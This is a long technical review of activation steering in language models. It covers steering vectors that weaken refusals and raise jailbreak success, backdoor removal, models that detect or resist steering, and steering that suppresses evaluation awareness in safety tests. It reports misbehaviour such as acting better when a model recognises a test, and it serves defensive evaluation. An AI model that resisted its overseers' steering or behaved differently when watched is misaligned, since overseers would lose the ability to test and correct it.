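Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes. To show that a steering vector's direction matters, a developer has to compare it with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and token positions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and the steering vector typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so random vectors contain almost none of the intended direction. If the steering vector's direction were no better than random, it would outperform all of 19 random vectors only 5% of the time, and all of 99 only 1% of the time.

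Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random vector may be too weak a baseline. For a stricter comparison, the developer can shuffle the labels on the examples, compute the difference of means between the mixed groups and rescale it to the length of the steering vector. The result resembles real activations but has no systematic connection to the behaviour.

*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 paper by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, shows why this kind of baseline is useful. The researchers tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden triggers for misbehaviour like those in Hubinger and colleagues' models, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about open models from which someone has removed the refusal direction, because that person could have added a backdoor at the same time. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated"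 in their names, the usual label for models with the refusal direction removed.

They built their direction from six questions in an Anthropic post about probes that detect such backdoors. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who downloads the model would not know the trigger.

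A direction that detects a behaviour may therefore be useless for controlling it, because a probe needs only some activity that accompanies the behaviour, while steering has to change something that causes it. Without the random directions for comparison, the researchers could have credited the probe direction with any backdoor that stopped working. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, since a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph.

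Comparing the steering vector with a written instruction is also essential, because prompting beat every steering method on AxBench, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, and fine-tuning came second. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but not for steering towards them, which fits the result on backdoors.

For a safety control, the comparison has to cover more than ordinary questions, because other text can outweigh an instruction, as it did for the prompted models in the MANCELLE-3B tests. The developer should run the prompt and the vector on the same changed inputs, including hostile ones, and also test the two together. A vector that does worse than the prompt on ordinary questions could still be useful if it keeps working when a user argues against the instruction.

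### Whether a direction is a concept

Many researchers explain steering with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activations. Hewitt tested two parts of this idea. The first is that moving further along a direction strengthens the same concept. The second is that adding two directions combines their concepts, so adding "feedback" and "informal style" would give informal feedback.

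Hewitt's single vector steers for a different task at each of four strengths, including writing responses with a negative tone at one of them. This contradicts the claim that a vector's length, which sets its strength, controls only the intensity of one behaviour.

Nonlinear layers make this possible. Suppose that a later layer responds to a push of strength $a$ with two signals:

$$A = \max(0, a - 1) - 2\max(0, a - 3), \qquad B = \max(0, a - 3)$$

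Raising the strength from 2 to 5 changes $A$ from 1 to 0 and $B$ from 0 to 2. If $A$ led to answers in French and $B$ to answers in verse, the same direction would produce French at a strength of 2 and verse at a strength of 5. This invented example is far simpler than a real model, but the effect requires only functions that switch on past a threshold.

In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model to a different task, but adding them together steered it to an unrelated third task. An operator therefore can't assume that two vectors that pass their tests separately will have a sensible effect when added together.

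These vectors were trained to produce this behaviour, while a difference of means comes from real examples. Hewitt sees no reason to think this makes a difference of means more natural, since averages in such a large space are odd too and trained vectors steer better. The experiments do not show how often ordinary vectors change their effect in this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

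In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the one for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. This may be partly because the autoencoder's features do not always match their descriptions. Still, a vector can evidently change behaviour without containing the feature researchers would expect.

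In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) argues that a single global direction does not explain why the same vector works on one input and fails on the next. Gao proposes a central axis with a plane across it, in which some sectors are sensitive to steering and others are not. Braun's simpler explanation is that a steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, while some behaviours may need a change that depends on the input.

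### Judging a vector by its results

A developer can use a steering vector without settling what it represents. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) computed vectors from the difference in activations between inputs with and without an instruction. Steering with these vectors made models follow requirements such as an output format more closely. A short program can check whether an answer is in the right format, and that check doesn't depend on what the vector represents.

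The steering that GPT-6 Astra built into a small Qwen model is another example, because anyone can count how many mathematics problems the model solves. Wang and colleagues found that the strength of this steering depends on the model's current activations, and that training a second vector to set the strength improved the results further. The single-neuron vectors that Shone and Dunlap tested also steered about as well as trained methods. These successes are compatible with Hewitt's view that adding vectors works well and that developers should rely on strong evaluations instead of the linear hypothesis.

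The dispute matters for untested inputs. If a direction were a concept, a developer would have some reason to expect a vector that works on short questions to work in long conversations, at other strengths and alongside other vectors. Without that assumption, the evidence covers only the conditions in the test. Even under those conditions, a vector that fails on none of 300 test inputs could still fail on about 1% of similar ones. That failure rate may be acceptable for output format, where software can detect a bad answer and ask for another. The same test result is much less reassuring for a backdoor, because the one input that matters may be a trigger that the developer does not know.

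## Checking what steering damages

A steering vector can weaken the model's refusals even if its purpose is unrelated to safety and it works as intended on every test input.

### Steering for helpfulness and for JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested three older open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B) with two vectors that a company might plausibly use. The first was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests. To build it, the researchers paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a refusing and a compliant opening, then extracted the main direction that separated the two. The second made models answer in JSON. It was the average difference in activations between 400 prompts with an instruction to use JSON and the same prompts without it.

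Both vectors worked. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and Llama 2's share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%. The researchers then sent the models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, without disguising them. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%.

The first result is not very surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, and the software added it to every request. The JSON result is more worrying, since an output format has no obvious connection to refusal.

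Steering also helped attackers who could only send text. An automated attack that rewrites each request succeeded against Llama 2 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's increases of 4 and 6 points represent two and three extra harmful answers.

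The measured damage depends heavily on which classifier judges the responses. On another set of harmful requests, Llama 3's refusal rate fell 14 points according to one classifier, from 25% without steering to 11% with the compliance vector. According to a second classifier, it fell 56 points, from 86% to 30%.

Tests of ordinary response quality would have missed the problem. On harmless questions, a judge model preferred all three models' answers more often with the compliance vector than without it. *MetaSteer* (2026), which presents a newer steering method, similarly reports that steering had little effect on scores for knowledge and truthfulness but could weaken refusals in some contexts.

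### Random directions and harmless features

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering a model in even a random direction can make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers steered models with 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, and tested the models on the 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set. Averaged over all vectors and requests, Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10% of the time. The researchers counted incoherent answers as safe, so they did not inflate these figures. They also left special tokens unsteered, which made the answers more coherent.

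They then steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and 11% of answers were harmful. Of these features, 668 broke the model's refusal of at least five requests, and the worst, which represented "brand identity", broke its refusal of 49. A feature that broke the refusal of one request often failed on others, even in the same category, so a developer who tries only a few harmful requests could easily miss the damage.

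The estimates in *The Rogue Scalpel* have since come down. The preprint reported 2–27% for random directions and found autoencoder features 2 to 4 points worse. The ICLR conference version reports 1–13% and describes the two as comparable.

These pushes were also very strong, 1.5 to 2 times as long as a typical activation. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used only strengths that left the text intact. They steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and scored the answers for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, while real steering vectors had side effects on a third to a half of the other behaviours, typically of 0.20 to 0.25. Random directions therefore seem to do most of their damage at high strengths, but ordinary steering vectors can do damage at strengths developers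 would use.

### Vectors from a badly trained model

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector could produce the same effect without changing the model's weights.

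Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding requests. The steering vector was the average difference between the two models' activations. The researchers added it to the original model while it read each prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer. They did the same with secure code for comparison.

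The table gives the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The original model scored 0% on both.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Original model with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 19.8%, 28.7% | 23.3%, 35.3% |
| Secure code | 9.9%, 15.0% | 0%, 0% |

Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also produced harmful answers. Insecure-code vectors also worked on five other models, with StrongREJECT rates from 11.2% for Gemma 3 12B to 57.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

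The secure-code result suggests that the content of the training data matters, and that steering at this strength is not harmful in itself. But the researchers did not rescale the two vectors to the same length. If fine-tuning on secure code changes the activations less, the secure-code vector would be shorter and would also have steered the model less strongly. Comparing the vectors at equal lengths would settle this.

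The study's title is also broader than its tests can support. Both test sets consist of direct requests for harmful help, so they measure whether the model stops refusing across many subjects. Betley and colleagues' models could still refuse such requests while behaving badly in open conversation, which these tests don't cover.

In a separate experiment on StrongREJECT, the share of harmful answers was 0.3% at a steering strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and 0% at 5. But only four of the 313 answers at strength 5 were coherent. A developer who counted only harmful answers would miss this damage and conclude that the strongest setting was as safe as no steering.

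### Two explanations for the lost refusals

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering changes how an answer begins. Models usually refuse in their first few words, and once an answer has begun with "Sure" or an opening bracket, the model tends to continue that way. They tested this by comparing next-token probabilities with and without each vector. The difference was largest in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests.

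The other explanation is that the vector happens to point partly away from refusal. Suppose that a model refuses when an activation's component along a direction $w$ is above a threshold. Steering changes that component by a fixed amount:

$$(h + a\,v)\cdot w = h \cdot w + a\,(v \cdot w)$$

In an invented example, a model refuses requests that score above 1.5. A plain harmful request scores 3.0, and a disguised version scores 1.8. A steering vector that lowers every score by 0.5 leaves the plain request at 2.5, so the model still refuses it, but the disguised request falls to 1.3 and the model answers. This would explain why steering often does much more damage when someone is also attacking the model.

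Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that pattern in six models in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness from pairs of multiple-choice answers, then tested them on JailbreakBench. Without an attack, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With two simple attacks, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

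A trait's name was a poor predictor of its effect. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models more resistant to attacks, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. The cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor. In five of the six models, it explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how much steering changed the success rate of one attack. In the smallest model, it explained almost nothing. Judging from the published statistics, each of these correlations rests on only about nine vectors.

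Li and colleagues then tested whether the overlap caused the damage by removing each vector's component along the refusal direction and steering with what was left. The effect on attacks shrank by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. It should have almost disappeared if the overlap were the whole cause, so the usual refusal direction accounts for only a small part of the damage.

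Ong and colleagues found even less support for this explanation. In their three models, similarity to the refusal direction was not positively correlated with a vector's effect on refusal. They also found pairs of behaviours where steering towards the first increased the second, but steering towards the second reduced the first. For example, steering one Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same whichever comes first, so it can't predict both results. A developer should not treat a low similarity to the refusal direction as evidence that a vector is safe.

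This may be partly because several distinct directions can steer safety refusals about equally well, as *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports. A steering vector could avoid the direction a developer checks and still shift the model's activations against another.

Evidence from the first few tokens doesn't show which explanation is right, because a push away from refusal would also change how the answer begins. The two explanations may describe different stages of the same process. Switching the vector on only after the first few tokens would test this directly. If refusals then stayed intact, they would be vulnerable mainly at the opening. If the model began to refuse and then complied anyway, the vector must also affect later tokens.

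Another reason for caution is that a request's position in a plot of the model's activations evidently does not determine whether the model refuses it. In Xiong and colleagues' two-dimensional plot for Llama 3, the compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful requests into the region for harmless ones, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. Yet by the second classifier's count, the compliance vector reduced refusals from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector reduced them only to 83%.

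### Separating out the harmful part

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for the harmful part of a vector by training instead of assuming that it was the refusal direction. They learn a direction $r$ of length 1, remove the vector's component along it and rescale the result to the original length:

$$\tilde v = v - (r \cdot v)\,r, \qquad v^* = \tilde v\,\frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert \tilde v \rVert}$$

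If $v$ is $(3, 4)$ and $r$ is $(0, 1)$, removing the part of $v$ along $r$ leaves $(3, 0)$, and rescaling to the original length gives $(5, 0)$. The remaining part is stronger than it was in $v$.

Training chooses $r$ to solve a problem with two limits:

$$\min_r\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \epsilon, \quad L_{\text{over-refusal}} \le 0$$

The first loss is high when steering makes words such as "cannot" less likely in the first four tokens of the answer to a harmful request. The second measures how much the corrected vector's output differs from the original vector's on prompts that call for the steered behaviour. The third is above zero if steering makes refusal words more likely on harmless requests. The software adjusts the weight of each limit during training, increasing it when the limit is broken.

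Both limits are necessary. Dropping them for a vector on Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 points.

Li and Kasneci's method, CAST, is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' gated method of the same name. Li and Kasneci tested theirs on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three vectors, for plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack, three of which were not used in training. The last column compares the corrected vector's effect on the intended behaviour with the original vector's.

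| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

Removing the learned direction restored nearly all of the lost safety, and on the Qwen models the attacks were less successful than they were without steering. The main loss of steering effect was on Qwen2.5-14B, where vectors that increased a behaviour kept only about 75% of their effect. The rescaling step may be part of the reason some effects grew.

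A correction trained only on the first four tokens made whole answers safer, which supports the explanation that the opening of an answer matters. Removing the direction it found worked much better than removing the usual refusal direction. However, removing a purely harmful part should only return a model to its normal level of safety, and both Qwen models became safer than that. The corrected vectors must therefore push towards refusal themselves, which the safety loss rewards.

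Some results are worse than the averages. The researchers trained the correction at strengths of 0.25 or 0.5. With the corrected corrigibility vector on Llama at a strength of 1.5, one attack still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering. That is far better than the 47.2-point increase with the original vector, but it would be a serious regression in a deployed model.

The correction also did not restore the lost ability. At a strength of 1, the three original vectors lowered Llama's score on school mathematics by an average of 6.1 points, and the corrected ones by 6.7. False refusals on the harmless prompts in XSTest rose slightly, to at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's rate.

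A developer has to train a new direction for each vector, which takes 90 minutes to two hours on one data-centre graphics processor. The learned directions were similar but not interchangeable. When the researchers averaged the three directions and removed the average from a new sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-7B, the increase in attack success fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. Training a separate direction for that vector brought the attack success rate 5.5 points below normal.

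The method also worked on a vector for concise answers. The original vector raised the average attack success rate by 8 points, although brevity has nothing to do with safety. The corrected vector lowered the rate to 12.3 points below normal and kept answers just as short.

Xiong and colleagues also tried a remedy that takes less work, rebuilding their compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with compliant openings and 50 harmful requests with refusals. On Llama 3, the attack success rate on undisguised requests was 5% with the new vector, compared with 36% with the original and 4% without steering in the same experiment. Under the automated attack, the rates were 76% with the new vector, 93% with the original and 73% without steering. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 2% to 1%. This result is preliminary and comes from one model, but the method takes almost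 no effort to try before training a correction.

### Testing with the vector on and off

Before deployment, the developer should run the same tests with the vector on and off, at the layers and strengths the operator will use.

| Measure | Inputs | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests, both plain and under attack | Share of harmful answers, by subject |
| Over-refusal | Ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound alarming | Share of refusals, full and partial |
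| Fluency | Every answer from the first two tests, plus long answers | Coherence, repetition and empty replies |
| Ability | Mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and the operator's own tasks | Accuracy on each test separately |

The refusal test should include attacks that adapt to the steered model, because different prompts may work on it than on the unsteered model. The developer should turn external filters off for this comparison or log their blocks separately, then test the complete system with the filters on.

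The developer should classify each answer to a harmful request as harmful, refused or incoherent. Xiong and colleagues' two classifiers gave results 61 points apart for the same unsteered model, so the developer should use at least two judges and read a sample of the answers, particularly those the judges disagree on.

The developer should also compare results request by request. Suppose a test has 400 harmful requests, and steering makes the model answer 14 that it refused before and refuse four that it answered before. The refusal rate falls by only 2.5 points. But if the vector had no effect, changes would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. The 14 new harmful answers are also worth reading, because they may share a subject or wording.

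Testing every other behaviour this way would take a lot of computing. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 steered answers per model to measure side effects. They also developed a forecasting method that needs only about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers. It estimates how the vector will change activations a few layers later, then uses probes to predict which behaviours will change. For the largest predicted effects, it predicted the direction of change correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method is useful for deciding what else to test, but too unreliable to replace a direct test of refusal.

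The developer should set a limit for each measure before seeing the results, such as no more than one extra harmful answer per 100 requests. If a vector exceeds a limit, the developer can lower its strength, gate it, correct it or use a written instruction instead. Each of these changes the model's behaviour, so the developer has to run all four tests again. Xiong and colleagues also recommend retesting after any change to the vector, its layers or its strength.

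## Testing whether a model notices or resists steering

The tests so far add a vector and check how the answer changes, without accounting for the possibility that the model notices or resists. A more capable model might detect the change in its activations, or return to its original answer while the vector is still being applied, so a control that works on today's model could fail on the next one.

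### Detection, report and resistance

A model may detect steering without mentioning it in its output, or mention it and still follow the vector. "Detect" here means that the model computes something that differs between steered and unsteered runs and could affect its answer, not that it has any experience of the steering.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model detects steering | An internal signal that appears with many different vectors and not without them |
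| The model reports steering | More reports with steering than without, before its own text gives the steering away |
| The model resists steering | A smaller change in behaviour than in a comparable model at the same strength |

For reports, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares two rates:

$$\text{TPR} = P(\text{report} \mid \text{steered}), \qquad \text{FPR} = P(\text{report} \mid \text{not steered})$$

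A model counts as aware only if it reports steering more often when it is steered than when it isn't. If it says yes in 30% of runs either way, its answers don't indicate whether it was steered. The study scores naming the concept separately, because a model can correctly detect steering but misidentify the concept.

A model's denial that it was steered is weak evidence too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to an earlier part of a Qwen-32B model's context, and by default the model denied any change. When the researchers decoded the activations between layers into words, they found a clear detection signal that the final layers weakened. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity to the vectors from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

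The model's answers gave 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had added, up from 0.61. Always naming the right concept would give about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common, so the model was still often wrong about which concept it was.

### What Claude models reported without special training

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes Anthropic's best-known experiments on whether models notice steering. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. Each injected thought was a vector, computed as the model's activation for "Tell me about" followed by a word, minus its average activation for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, because after naming it, the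 model could have inferred the steering from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also added them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. It did not say yes more often.

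The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 20% of the time without steering and 42% with it, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised an injected concept. In ordinary use, these models would therefore probably not report an operator's steering. Random vectors were also harder to detect. The model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were scaled to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main test.

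Lindsey told the news site Transformer, in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, that the ability "emerged without training". Pretrained models without assistant training did no better than chance, so ordinary assistant training appears to bring out the ability.

### Training models to detect steering

Developers can train a model to detect steering far more reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on vectors for 500 concepts. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector that the model had to name. In a quarter, the prompt suggested the wrong concept. The rest contained random noise or no vector, and the model had to say that it detected nothing. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction examples to preserve the models' general abilities. Training took about four hours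 per model on one data-centre graphics processor.

They then tested 121 new concepts. The table shows the five models they also tested for resistance, by steering them towards a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions, at six strengths. Each pair of figures gives the result before and after detection training.

| Model | Steering detected | Concept named after training | Steered to the wrong answer |
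|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9%, 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2%, 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0%, 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1%, 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6%, 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2%, 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0%, 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0%, 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1%, 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0%, 42.6% |

In the main test, no trained model reported steering when it was not being steered. But in a separate test on Gemma that varied the token position, false-positive rates were 4% to 6%.

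Detection depended on how strong the push was. Gemma detected none of the vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected such a threshold from a simple statistical model. If ordinary activations have a bell-shaped distribution and vary independently along each number $j$ with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the signal available to the best possible detector is

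$$\text{SNR} = a\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{v_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Adding the vector $(2, 0)$ at a strength of 1 shifts the first number by 2. If activations vary along that number with a standard deviation of 4, the signal is 2/4 = 0.5, and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 13% of steered runs. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the signal is 4 and the same detector would catch about 99%. A push of this size is therefore hard to detect only in directions where activations already vary a lot.

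The trained detector detected 64% to 96% of vectors built by other methods when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% when the similarity was below 0.3. A developer who finds that a model can't detect one kind of vector has therefore learned little about whether it can detect other kinds.

### Why detection did not bring resistance

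Steering produced the wrong answer more often in all five models after they were trained to detect it. Part of the increase comes from improved fluency. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B model's answers were incoherent, while the trained model still wrote clearly but tended to give the wrong answer. Damage from the training may explain another part, since a model that has become worse at answering questions may also be easier to push towards a wrong answer. Gemma's steering success rate rose the most, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

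Training also made the model less safe. Without steering, the trained Qwen 32B model complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Steering with a compliance vector at the highest strength raised the trained model's rate by 32 points, to 55%, and the original's by 18 points, to 19%, so this test showed no sign of resistance either. The researchers classified the answers by matching set phrases, which makes the exact rates less certain than the direction of the change.

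Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the lost refusals to fine-tuning in general, which can weaken safety training even when the examples are harmless. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the ordinary instructions alone would show whether the detection examples made the model refuse even less.

The detector's mechanism suggests why it gives no protection. In Gemma, the layers after the injection gradually turned the effects of different vectors towards one shared direction, which led the model to report steering. When the researchers added the predicted result of this turning at the last layer, the model was as likely to report steering as after ordinary steering. Adding the original vector there did not have this effect. The shared direction affects what the model says about steering, but nothing in the training made later layers use it to cancel the vector's effect. Training a model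 to answer correctly despite steering might do that, but these experiments did not test it.

### Models that correct themselves while steered

Some models recover from steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated subject. They set each vector's strength so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

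Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved the answer by doing so in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts.

A model can restart its answer because it reads the off-topic text, without detecting the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama the start of the off-topic answers, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the same test. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's, so the vector was still interfering after the restart.

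The text a model writes after correcting itself is better evidence of resistance. The researchers scored how relevant the model's text was while steering continued. The score averaged 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered run, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having on-topic text to continue from explains 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained. The rest could come from an internal mechanism, or from a correction being more useful context than an ordinary passage.

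Prompts can strengthen this behaviour. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised Llama's restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and its successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such a prompt could help the model resist an attacker's steering, but it might also weaken the effect of the operator's own vector. A developer should test a safety vector together with any system prompt that tells the model to check its work. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant subjects, so they did not measure whether models resist steering towards refusal or honesty.

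### Steering in tests of evaluation awareness

Developers also use steering to check their own safety tests. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the situation as a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Such good behaviour is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use. If developers weaken the activations that represent this recognition and the model behaves worse, the original result was too favourable.

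Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic steered the model with autoencoder features and with contrasts such as "a fiction scenario" versus "a real scenario", according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. The model's responses mentioned less often that it was being tested, and some of the vectors made misaligned answers more common.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a later version of the experiment. The researchers used paired prompts to build vectors for three concepts: recognising a test, expecting someone to monitor the output, and behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to 0.1 times the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Higher strengths began to produce strange text. For comparison, they also steered with contrasts unrelated to safety,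 such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it.

Subtracting the three vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with human misuse increased most. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still behaved better overall than two earlier Claude models without steering. Anthropic ran this experiment on an early version of the model, so the size of the effect may differ in the final version. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

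Another possible explanation for the rise in cooperation with misuse is that steering can weaken refusals even when its purpose is unrelated. The neutral train vectors had smaller effects, which counts against this explanation, but a few such vectors aren't enough to rule it out.

If a model resists steering meant to make it treat tests as real, the results would look more reassuring than they should. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it treats 80% of the test scenarios as tests, the developer observes misbehaviour in 2.8%. Steering that lowers this share to 20% raises the observed rate to 8.2%, which reveals the problem. If the model resists and the share falls only to 70%, the observed rate is 3.7%, and the developer may conclude that evaluation awareness hardly matters.

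Detecting steering could cause problems even if the model doesn't resist it, because the model might treat the steering as evidence of a test. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* raised this worry about the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, but doubted that models could detect steering well enough yet for it to make a large difference.

A steered model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions is not enough to check the steering. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences and found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the turns in Mythos Preview's behavioural tests, mostly where the text did not mention it, compared with about 0.3% of turns in real coding sessions at the company. The developer should also use a tool like this on the steered runs, to see whether the vector removed the awareness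 or only the mentions of it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes similar readouts, showing that the model behaved both well and badly in situations it internally represented as tests. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the readouts linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. A steering experiment could provide one if the model doesn't resist the steering.

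### Whether steering will soon stop working

A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that developers should plan for resistance now. Steering works only when it is too strong for the model to recover from but too weak to make its text break down. If more capable models can recover from stronger steering, this range could disappear. The post notes that evaluation awareness went from a curiosity in early 2024 to a serious obstacle for testers by late 2025, and suggests that resistance could grow as quickly.

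Its author had Claude run a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Claude asked the models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while a steering vector pushed them from "hawk" towards "owl". It also used five simple programming questions to measure how much the steering damaged their other abilities. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left some of their programming ability intact, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tested on three smaller models, showed the same trend.

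Commenters on the post object that this was the simplest kind of steering and that better methods may improve along with the models. Pushing a larger model's activations in a straight line may take them outside their normal range, and steering at several layers might work better. One commenter reported no clear decline with model size using a different method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. The author agrees that better methods could help but says developers would have to keep finding them.

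The choice of task is a more serious problem. Large models probably store a well-known fact redundantly across many layers, and the author suspects this explains most of the result. A model's estimate of whether a conversation is a test is uncertain, so it may be easier to change. Anthropic changed the behaviour of Mythos Preview, a far stronger model than any Gemma 3, by steering it.

Still, the trend with size has some support. Ali and colleagues (2025), cited by McKenzie and colleagues, found that difference-of-means steering became less effective in larger Llama 2 models. That could happen even if the models don't detect the steering, because a larger model has more layers and more redundant ways to reach its usual answer.

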